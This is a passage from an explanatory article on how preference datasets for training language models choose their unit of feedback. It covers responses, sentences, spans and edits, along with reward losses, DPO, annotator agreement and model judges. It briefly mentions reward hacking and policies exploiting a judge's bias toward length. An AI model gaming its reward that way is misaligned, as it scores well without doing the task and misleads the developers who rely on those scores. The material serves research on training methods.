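# Choosing the unit of feedback in preference datasets: whole responses, steps, sentences, spans and edits

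## What one label can be about

A preference dataset is a collection of judgments about text written by language models. Developers train models on these judgments when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. Typically an annotator, who may be a paid worker, a user or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on these choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it was central to the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

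Anyone building a preference dataset has to decide how much text each judgment covers. That piece of text is the *unit of feedback*. It can be a *response* (the complete text a model returns to one prompt), a *step* (one delimited move in a solution), a *segment* (a piece cut by a fixed rule, such as a sentence), a *span* (a stretch whose boundaries the annotator chooses) or a correction. The choice affects how long annotators take, how often they disagree and what a model can learn from their work.

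A small example makes the differences concrete. Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and why Paris kept it, and a model answers in four sentences:

> (1) Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for a world's fair. (2) It opened in 1899. (3) Its permit ran for twenty years, until 1909. (4) The city then decided to keep it.

Sentence 2 is false because the tower opened in 1889. Sentence 4 is true but omits the reason the user asked for, which is that the tower had become valuable as a radio antenna.

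### From labels to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three stages. A developer trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimizes the language model against the reward model. A *reward model* is a model trained on feedback to score text. The standard version takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$.

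The data for the second stage are *preference pairs*: two texts for the same prompt, one labelled better than the other. Say the annotator sees the Eiffel answer beside a rival that gives the right date and the reason, and picks the rival. To turn that choice into a training signal, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one text depends only on the difference between the two scores. Write $y_w$ for the preferred text and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

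$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the rival 2 and the Eiffel answer 1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes harder to reverse the order.

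In the third stage the model in training, which the literature calls the policy and writes as $\pi_\theta$, answers new prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is included because a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. On other text, the policy may score well without doing the task better, which is called *reward hacking*.

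The separate reward model is optional. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the policy that maximizes the objective above and solve for the reward. The result is $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Both texts in a pair answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much likelier the policy makes a text than the frozen copy does. The loss for one pair is then

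$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Direct preference optimization (*DPO*) trains on the preference pairs without fitting a reward model or sampling from the policy during training.

### Where a single reward goes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and reinforcement learning needs a reward for each of those choices. The score belongs to the whole response. The usual rule, which Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, write out before departing from it, puts the score on the last token, $T$, and nothing anywhere else:

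$$r_t = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(The drift penalty applies at every token, but it doesn't measure quality.) So in the Eiffel answer, the token "1899" gets zero reward, and the low score arrives at the end of sentence 4, even though that sentence is true. *Credit assignment* means working out which parts of a text led to its score, and a single final reward leaves all of it to the learning algorithm.

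Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF systems, trains an additional network to estimate $V(s_t)$, the reward still to come given the text so far. In the simplest setting, the credit for a token is its own reward plus the change in that estimate, $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. If the estimate is 0.6 before "1899" and 0.2 after it, the token receives −0.4, which correctly puts the blame on the date. But no label marks the date, so the network has to learn from many scored responses that the estimate should fall there. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) calls accurate value estimates over thousands of tokens notoriously hard to train.

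Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples several responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. The usual version also divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response then gets the same credit. If three of four sampled answers have reward 1 and the Eiffel answer has reward 0, the mean is 0.75. Without the division, every token of the Eiffel answer then gets −0.75, including the correct "1909".

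Coarse credit can still sort good tokens from bad ones by averaging over samples. If all four answers are equally long and open with the same first sentence, that sentence receives +0.25 three times and −0.75 once, which sums to zero. Only the places where the answers differ get a net update. The longer the text, the more there is to average out. Zhang reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged some 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Under GRPO, a wrong tool call on the third turn of such a run gets the same penalty as all the sound work after it.

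DPO has the same problem in another form. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes DPO as rewarding the response as a whole, with token-level credit left implicit. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token carries an implicit reward of $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. A label constrains only the difference between the two responses' total rewards, not how each total is divided among the tokens.

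Labels on whole responses can sometimes produce usable credit for individual tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on comparisons between whole summaries. They then planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer: a salary of 250k instead of 38k, and a "management" position instead of an entry-level one. The implicit rewards singled out the planted words and barely changed elsewhere. However, the evidence is a few illustrated cases with glaring errors, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

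### Three choices that look like one

"Sentence-level feedback" can refer to any of three separate decisions: having annotators read sentences, having them label sentences, or giving the model a reward at each sentence.

What annotators read affects how accurately they label a unit. An annotator with an encyclopedia marks sentence 2 of the Eiffel answer as false. One who sees only the answer notices that 1899 plus twenty is not 1909, but has to guess which date is wrong. One who sees only sentence 2 has no reason to object. All three label the same unit, but with different amounts of *label noise*, the share of labels that differ from what a careful, fully informed annotator would give. Annotators may also need to read much more than the unit they label. Lambert notes that in data from multi-turn conversations, annotators normally give a preference only at the final turn, although they need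 the whole exchange to judge it.

The reward can apply to a different unit from the one the annotator labelled. Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark spans containing errors. The workers rarely agreed on exact boundaries, so the researchers recorded in the training data only whether each sentence or clause contained an error, and they assigned the reward to the last token of that segment. A reward given at several points within a response, as here, is called a *dense reward*.

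A label for a whole response can also be applied to its parts. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns from labels for the final result, such as whether a solution reached the right answer. In the implementation that Lambert describes, training copies that label onto every token of the response. If the Eiffel answer is labeled "wrong", even the tokens of its correct first sentence become training examples of a wrong answer. The model makes a prediction at every token, although nobody has judged anything smaller than the response.

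*S2T-RLHF* (2026) splits a response's reward $R$ into sentence shares $\omega_s R$, where the weights are never negative and sum to one, and then splits each share among the sentence's tokens. The shares only rescale the response's overall credit, so no sentence can get credit of the opposite sign. Suppose the Eiffel answer earns a credit of +1 because its competitors were worse, and the four weights are 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The false sentence then gets +0.1, which is less than the other sentences get but still positive. By contrast, an annotator who labels sentences directly can mark it false and leave the others alone. A dense reward therefore doesn't show that the labels are fine-grained, and a dataset's documentation should make clear which of the two it is describing.

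### Comparing two texts and judging one

Labels can also be comparative or absolute. A comparative label records how one text ranks against another, while an absolute label records a judgment of one text by itself, such as a thumbs-up, a score from 1 to 5, or the word "false".

A comparison gives no information about the absolute quality of either response, because the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues show in the DPO paper that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Scores of 2 and 1 for the rival and the Eiffel answer therefore fit the annotator's choice as well as −7 and −8, and the label alone doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. Lambert warns that the "chosen" answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If the Eiffel answer beats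 a rival with three false dates, the wrong date "1899" is part of the preferred text, and DPO's update raises its probability along with that of the rest of the answer.

Absolute labels call for a different loss. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list squared error for numerical ratings and cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels. With a label $\ell$ of 1 for acceptable and 0 for faulty, and a predicted probability $p$, the cross-entropy is

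$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\big[\ell \log p + (1-\ell)\log(1-p)\big]$$

An absolute label doesn't involve a second text, which suits small units because a sentence rarely has a natural counterpart in another response. Another answer about the Eiffel Tower, for example, may give the date in its first sentence or not at all. To compare steps, someone has to generate alternatives that continue from the same preceding text. Liu and colleagues cite Tree-PLV, which builds branching trees of reasoning to collect such preferences. Most step and span datasets use absolute labels, which take less work.

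An absolute label can assert different things, so it needs a definition. For *process reward models* (PRMs), which score each step, Liu and colleagues separate labels for whether a step is correct from labels for how likely the solution is to succeed from that point. The two labels differ for sentence 3 of the Eiffel answer. The sentence is correct, but the answer already contains an error by then, so it has no chance of being fully accurate.

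Absolute labels have their own weakness, since annotators differ in strictness. An annotator who scores everything a point lower than a colleague will disagree with that colleague on every rating but on none of the resulting comparisons. Ratings can be converted into preference pairs, but they can't be recovered from those pairs. For example, UltraFeedback, a large dataset of model-written ratings, was converted into pairs by matching the top-rated response with a lower-rated one.

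A team that replaces response comparisons with sentence labels changes both the size of the unit and the kind of label, from relative to absolute. If the new data train a better model, the smaller unit may not be the reason. A fair control would include absolute ratings of whole responses, and readers should check for this control before crediting the smaller unit.

### One answer under four labels

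The table sets out what an annotator who knows the facts might record for the Eiffel answer.

| Unit | Recorded label | What it reveals | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | "The rival is better", or "2 out of 5" | The overall verdict, with the omission counted in | Where the faults lie, or how many there are |
| Sentence | Fine, false, fine, fine | Sentence 2 contains an error | Which words are wrong; the missing reason |
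| Span | "1899": false | The exact words at fault | The right date; the missing reason |
| Edit | "1899" becomes "1889"; sentence 4 gains "because it served as a radio antenna" | The place of both faults, and a remedy for each | Which fault matters more; whether the new text is good in absolute terms |

The whole-response label is the only one of the four that takes everything into account at once, but this makes it ambiguous. Each of the four sentences in the Eiffel answer may be sound or faulty, and the answer may or may not omit something. That makes 32 possible states, and a label of "flawed" rules out just one of them. A rubric, which is a list of criteria to score separately, can narrow down the kind of fault. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubrics that score criteria such as correctness and completeness one by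 one. Low marks on both would show that the Eiffel answer contains an error and omits something, but not where the error is.

Sentence and span labels miss omissions because there is no text to mark. Sentence 4 is true, so an annotator who can only choose "true" or "false" has to mark it true. The answer then scores three out of four. Deleting sentence 2 raises the score to three out of three, although the answer now contains neither of the two things the user asked for. Any reward that averages sentence labels encourages such deletions unless omissions are counted separately. Wu and colleagues added a separate label for missing information, which annotators could apply only to the whole output. They also had annotators locate the omission by marking the sentence in the source passage that held the missing fact.

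A smaller difficulty with spans is that careful annotators can agree about an error but label different spans for it. One might mark "1899", another "in 1899", and a third "opened in 1899".

An edit avoids the omission problem because an insertion is as easy to record as a replacement. The original and its corrected version form an *edit pair*, a preference pair in which the correction is the better text, and it works well with the DPO loss. The two texts are identical up to the first change, so the tokens before it have identical probabilities and cancel when the loss takes the difference between the texts. Sentence 1 and the words "It opened in" therefore contribute nothing to that difference, which begins with the two dates. Later words that the texts share cancel only approximately, because they follow different text.

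The quality of an edit is still limited by what the editor knows. An annotator without a reference could just as easily make the text consistent by changing 1909 to 1919, which would make a true sentence false and record the result as the preferred text. An annotator who fixes the date but overlooks the missing reason produces a correct comparison that doesn't record the second fault.

### Measuring agreement

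Dataset builders usually estimate label noise by having two people label the same items. Raw *inter-annotator agreement* is the share of items on which the two labels match. It is a poor basis for comparing units because some matches happen by chance, and chance matches are far more common when one label dominates.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same overall rates but assigned labels at random:

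$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give.

Suppose two annotators check 100 sentences for false statements, and each marks 10 as false. They agree that 5 are false and 85 are fine, so raw agreement is 90%. By chance they would both say "fine" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and both say "false" with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Suppose the same two people also compare 100 pairs of responses, and each prefers the first response half the time. Chance agreement is then 0.5, so if they agree on 72 pairs, kappa is 0.22 / 0.5, again 0.44. The two sets of labels are equally reliable after the correction for chance, even though raw agreement is 90% for the sentences and 72% for the pairs.

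Real data show similar gaps. For Zhang's credit-assignment survey, two researchers independently answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 42 papers. They agreed on 223 of the 252 answers (88.5%), but that overall percentage hides the weaker questions, since kappa for individual questions ranged from .543 to .909.

Neither number measures whether the labels are correct. Two annotators who don't check the facts in the Eiffel answer may both accept the wrong date, "1899", and that item then counts as agreement.

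## Comparing whole responses

Public preference datasets usually collect feedback on whole responses, and the annotator's task is to pick the better answer. Dataset builders differ in which answers they show, which replies they let annotators give and how much guidance they provide, all of which affect the labels.

### Collecting the comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, and labelers ranked four to nine answers to each. Ranking saves reading, because a labeler who ranks nine answers supplies 36 pairs. But those pairs overlap heavily, so they are worth much less than 36 separate comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within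 a single pass, so they grouped all the pairs from each prompt into a single training example.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) collected comparisons during conversations. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two answers and chose one to continue with, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. Dataset builders who sample answers from many models have to limit the number of pairs they compare. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) generated answers from 65 models, which would have meant 2,080 pairs per prompt. It sorted the answers into five clusters and compared one answer from each, which left ten pairs.

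How the responses are sampled also determines how hard they are to compare. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, between a human-written summary and a sample from a baseline model, but on only about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy. Labels will therefore probably get noisier if a team keeps sampling from its model as it improves.

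Annotators often have no preference between two responses. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) offered "equal" as an option, and annotators chose it for 31% of pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss can't use ties. Bai and colleagues left them out, along with the weakest preferences. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) removed the "equal" option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. They could decline to choose only by marking "neither response is valid". Even so, 22% of the pairs had an overall preference of zero after averaging, and the team excluded them from training.

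HelpSteer2-Preference also records the strength of each preference, from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"). Strength matters when a developer has to weigh one prompt against another. Suppose model A gives slightly more pleasant answers than model B to two prompts, but recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine on a third. Choices recorded without strength favor A by two to one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no training method restricted to such choices can systematically select the model people most prefer. It proposes asking annotators how much of a fixed budget they would spend on each improvement.

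Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared two ways of using the strength $m$ in the reward model's loss. Write $\Delta$ for the score of the preferred text minus the score of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss pushes the two scores at least $m$ apart, while the scaled loss treats a strong preference as $m$ copies of a weak one. With $\Delta = 1$ and $m = 3$, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones, the models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7.

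Strength labels may depend on who runs the annotation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used one vendor for general, science and coding prompts and another for multilingual ones. The first vendor's labels clustered around "better", while the second's clustered around no preference. The vendors may have trained their annotators differently, though easier multilingual prompts could also explain the gap. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids such problems by comparing strength only within a group, such as the choices of one annotator. It ranks these choices from fastest to slowest, assuming that quick choices reflect strong preferences, and trains the gaps between response scores to follow that order. In synthetic tests, this method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary training, but the response times were simulated too.

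Guidance for annotators has become stricter over time. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that diverse judgments would be as useful as a smaller, closely checked dataset. They didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with dead links. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators needed a relevant degree for science prompts and work experience for code. They could search the web but not use language models, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each of the 40,476 pairs, making at least 121,000 judgments in total.

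Builders can also ask labelers about several attributes separately. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer made things up. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness labels and 66.5% of safety labels, but only 61.7% of single overall preferences.

### Agreement before and after filtering

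*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies the individual labels in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces Arena Webdev Preferences, in which users ask two hidden models to build a website, try both results and vote. The dataset includes only votes from users who spent between one and ten minutes with the sites, which gives a rough idea of how long it takes to compare two working products.

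| Dataset | Size | Annotators | Label | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 answers each | About 40 contractors | Ranking | 72.6% between labelers |
| Helpful-harmless data, Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers | Choice at each turn | About 63% between crowdworkers and researchers |
| MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 pairs | Four per pair | Choice or tie, two strengths | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
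| HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | 7,118 pairs after filtering | Three to five per pair | Choice, three strengths, no tie | Weighted kappa 0.489; 0.878 after filtering |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 people, three to five per pair | Choice, three strengths, no tie | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |
| Arena Webdev Preferences, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* | 6,858 pairs | The user who wrote the prompt | Vote, ties removed | One vote per pair, so not measurable |

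These figures are not directly comparable. The percentages include chance matches, and the first two rows measure agreement between different groups. The weighted kappas penalize a disagreement by the square of its size. Write $O_{ij}$ for the share of items on which one annotator chose $i$ and the other $j$, and $E_{ij}$ for the share expected by chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

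On a scale from −3 to 3, weighted kappa penalizes two annotators who slightly prefer opposite answers (−1 and 1) no more than two who agree on the winner but not on the margin (1 and 3). A high weighted kappa therefore doesn't guarantee that annotators pick the same winner when two answers are close in quality.

Filtering affects measured agreement even more. For each pair, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. Suppose five annotators answer −3, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The rule keeps 1, 2 and 3 and records a clear preference for the second response, although two of the five preferred the first. This step raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and dropping the pairs that averaged zero raised it to 0.878, but both higher figures cover only labels that were kept because they agreed.

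Quality checks and filtering also raised agreement on the ratings in the parent dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), where kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. When Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded labels and turned the ratings into preferences, kappa was 0.389. Anyone judging a dataset should check agreement on the raw labels and the share of labels and pairs that the builders removed.

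### Why long answers are hard to compare

Suppose one answer about the Eiffel Tower gives the right opening date but not the reason Paris kept the tower. Its rival explains the reason well but gives the date as 1899. Each answer is better in one respect, so the annotator has to decide which fault is worse. In simple terms, annotator $a$ chooses according to the sign of

$$\sum_k w_{ak}\,d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the first answer's advantage on quality $k$ and $w_{ak}$ is the weight that this annotator gives to that quality. Let the two advantages be +1 for accuracy and −1 for completeness. An annotator with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 picks the first answer, and a colleague with the opposite weights picks the second. Both may have read carefully and noticed both faults, but their labels don't show how they weighed them.

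When responses are longer, a single preference judgment combines more qualities, which often favor different responses. Responses in HelpSteer3-Preference average about 1,700 characters, and coding responses about 2,100. The conversations that precede the responses average about 2,600 characters.

Annotators may also understand the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each can give the same answer every time, so repeating the question won't reveal that they interpret it differently.

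Separate questions may have raised agreement in *Safe RLHF* because annotators didn't have to weigh helpfulness against safety. The developer still has to make that trade-off during training, when combining the two scores into one objective, but at least the weights are then explicit.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates annotation errors from legitimate variation by the reason behind the label. A preference for shorter answers is legitimate variation, while misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button is an error that better training or a better interface can reduce.

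Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much disagreement between annotators comes from taste and how much from errors in the responses. They selected pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of the pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences over length and detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste.

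That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on small samples. The three researchers built the categories from 100 pairs per dataset and checked them on 50 more, where they reached a kappa of just under 0.6. A careless choice is also easy to justify after the fact. A better test is to show the same annotator the same pair again in a later session. Annotators should repeat a choice that reflects a stable taste, but they often won't repeat a slip. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such repeats, along with reworded questions and randomized order, partly to detect a third case, where the annotator has no preference and answers only because the task requires it.

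The distinction between errors and tastes matters because averaging affects them differently. If annotators err independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority of three is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. For $p = 0.72$ this gives 0.81. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This gain is smaller than the formula predicts, probably because labelers struggle with the same hard pairs and the researchers' own labels contain noise.

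Averaging ratings doesn't remove errors that tend in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found such errors in harm ratings from inconsistent annotators. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved the mean rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, aggregating their labels discards information. Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a long one. Adding annotators makes it more certain that the majority label will be "short", and a dataset that keeps only that label looks unanimous. A Bradley-Terry model trained on every individual label would ideally learn a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. A model trained only on the majority label can always lower its loss by widening the gap. Even with a gap of 0.41, a policy that maximizes reward would favor the short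 answer for everyone.

Keeping the individual labels helps only if the model can represent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, using either majority labels or all labels, and tested whether the gaps between scores distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the majority labels gave 0.458 and all labels gave 0.438. A model that predicted a mean and a variance for each response reached 0.615 and was just as good at predicting which response people chose. Xu and colleagues want dataset builders to publish individual labels partly because models of this kind need them.

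### Choosing between answers or rating each one

Developers have often assumed that comparisons are more reliable than ratings because annotators don't have to share a scale. Bansal and colleagues collected both for answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, and turned the ratings into preferences. Human annotators' comparisons and ratings agreed on only 41% of 500 pairs. Most of the mismatches were a tie in one format and a winner in the other, and the two formats produced opposite winners for 14% of pairs. When both produced a winner, they agreed about two times in three. Some of the mismatch may reflect differences between annotators rather than between formats.

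In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate course, rate and compare the responses in 720 pairs from Anthropic's data at different times. An annotator's two labels for a pair, one from rating and one from comparing, matched 60% of the time and named opposite winners 12% of the time. Comparisons were no more reliable than ratings. Weighted kappa between annotators was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons that included strength of preference. When Dsouza and Kovatchev reduced both to a simple preference, kappa was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons.

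The pairs that caused the strongest disagreement in each of the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter. A builder who discards "ambiguous" pairs therefore discards some that are hard only in one format.

Comparisons pick up small differences that a five-point scale misses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But overall, the rating differences correlated with the preferences at 0.90. This match was much closer than in the other two studies, probably partly because the annotators rated both responses one after the other and then compared them.

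The reward models trained on these two kinds of label also performed similarly. On RewardBench, the model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. Training the ratings model further on comparisons raised its score to 93.7. The case for collecting both labels while the annotator has the two texts open is stronger than the case for collecting either one alone.

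The choice of format can also distort evaluation, because a dataset can look better when its builders test it in the format they used to collect it. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, used each to pick the best of 64 answers, and had people judge the chosen answers against those of a reference model. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained one by 5.3. When people rated answers one by one, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the ratings-trained one by 5.0.

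### Human and model judges

Model-written labels are cheap. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison. They ran each comparison in both orders to counter position bias. At those prices, rating five answers to one prompt would cost about 3 cents, and comparing all ten pairs would cost about 13 cents.

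Models can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In the same study, a fourth person agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, and the model agreed with that majority 60.5% of the time. Jin and colleagues had three doctoral students and six newer models judge 300 pairs of Chinese answers. The students agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of pairs and with GPT-4 on 79% to 89%. For general text labeling, rather than response comparison, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models agreed with human coders better than crowdworkers did. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.33 for models and 0.20 for crowdworkers.

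High agreement among model judges can hide a lack of variety. The six models in Jin's study agreed with one another on about 90% to 96% of pairs, far more than the students did, so adding a second model to the panel may add little new information. Model judges also tend to name a winner when people are split. Zhang and colleagues found that one model judge named a winner for 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed.

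Style can sway model judges too. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) took pairs that four open models had already judged and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges reversed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers, but in 9% when they scored each one separately. When the two answers were equally good by design, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while direct comparisons tied 2% to 7% of the time.

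Tripathi and colleagues take this as evidence that separate scoring is more robust, but a score that rarely changes may also miss real differences. Jin and colleagues chose comparisons because separate scoring in their early trials often gave identical scores to answers with subtle differences. A builder who uses model judges could test both formats on a sample of human-labelled pairs, since the better choice depends on whether the answers differ more in substance or in style. Policies can also learn to exploit a judge's bias toward length and formatting.

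### The case for judging the whole response

Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback has its greatest advantage when people's intuitions are complex and easy to elicit but hard to formalize. Someone can tell that a reply to a grieving user is cold, or that a tutorial explains things in the wrong order, even when every sentence is acceptable. Wang, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a story, whose creativity, pace and plot no automatic check can verify. These qualities, like completeness, belong to the text as a whole.

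Comparing whole responses also doesn't require a dataset's builder to define errors in advance. Any fault that an annotator notices can affect the choice. To label spans or steps, the builder must first decide what counts as an error or a correct step, and annotators may have no way to record a fault that the builder didn't anticipate.

Users also receive whole answers. An Arena user can vote against a website they find clumsy without knowing which line of code is responsible. Most users see only one answer, though, so comparing answers doesn't exactly match normal use. Hired annotators also have to guess what the prompt's author wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. Collecting votes from the people who wrote the prompts avoids that problem.

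Noisy comparisons have trained useful models. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for those inside it, so they had learned more than the habits of particular labelers. At Anthropic, preference models were trained on helpfulness data, and the gap between their scores for two answers closely predicted how often people chose the higher-scoring one. Thousands of labels can give a good estimate of what annotators prefer on average, even though any single label may be unreliable.

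The method is weakest when the better answer depends on a fact that annotators don't check. Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on two human-written replies to a question about US presidential elections. In one, the writer admitted not knowing the answer. The other gave a fluent explanation but put the total number of electors at 270, when there are 538. The models scored the fluent reply much higher.

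## Labelling the steps of a solution

Comparing whole responses works badly when the better answer depends on something annotators don't check, such as a single line of a math solution. One wrong line can ruin an otherwise correct solution, and an annotator who skims it will probably miss the error. Step labels require the annotator to judge each line separately. Most of the evidence about them comes from mathematics, where experts can usually settle whether a line is right. Labelling the steps of agents, which search, run code and use other tools, raises problems that mostly don't arise in mathematics.

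### From a solution to a set of labels

Before annotators can label the steps of a solution, they have to be able to tell them apart. For PRM800K, OpenAI's large dataset of human step labels, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned the generator (the model that writes the solutions) to put one step on each line. Models without this training divide their work unevenly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that some solutions had a break after every short phrase, while others put several logical steps in one paragraph. Annotators can't apply one standard to pieces of such different sizes, so the researchers had a language model divide every solution again into more even steps. They discarded the few solutions whose final answer changed in the process.

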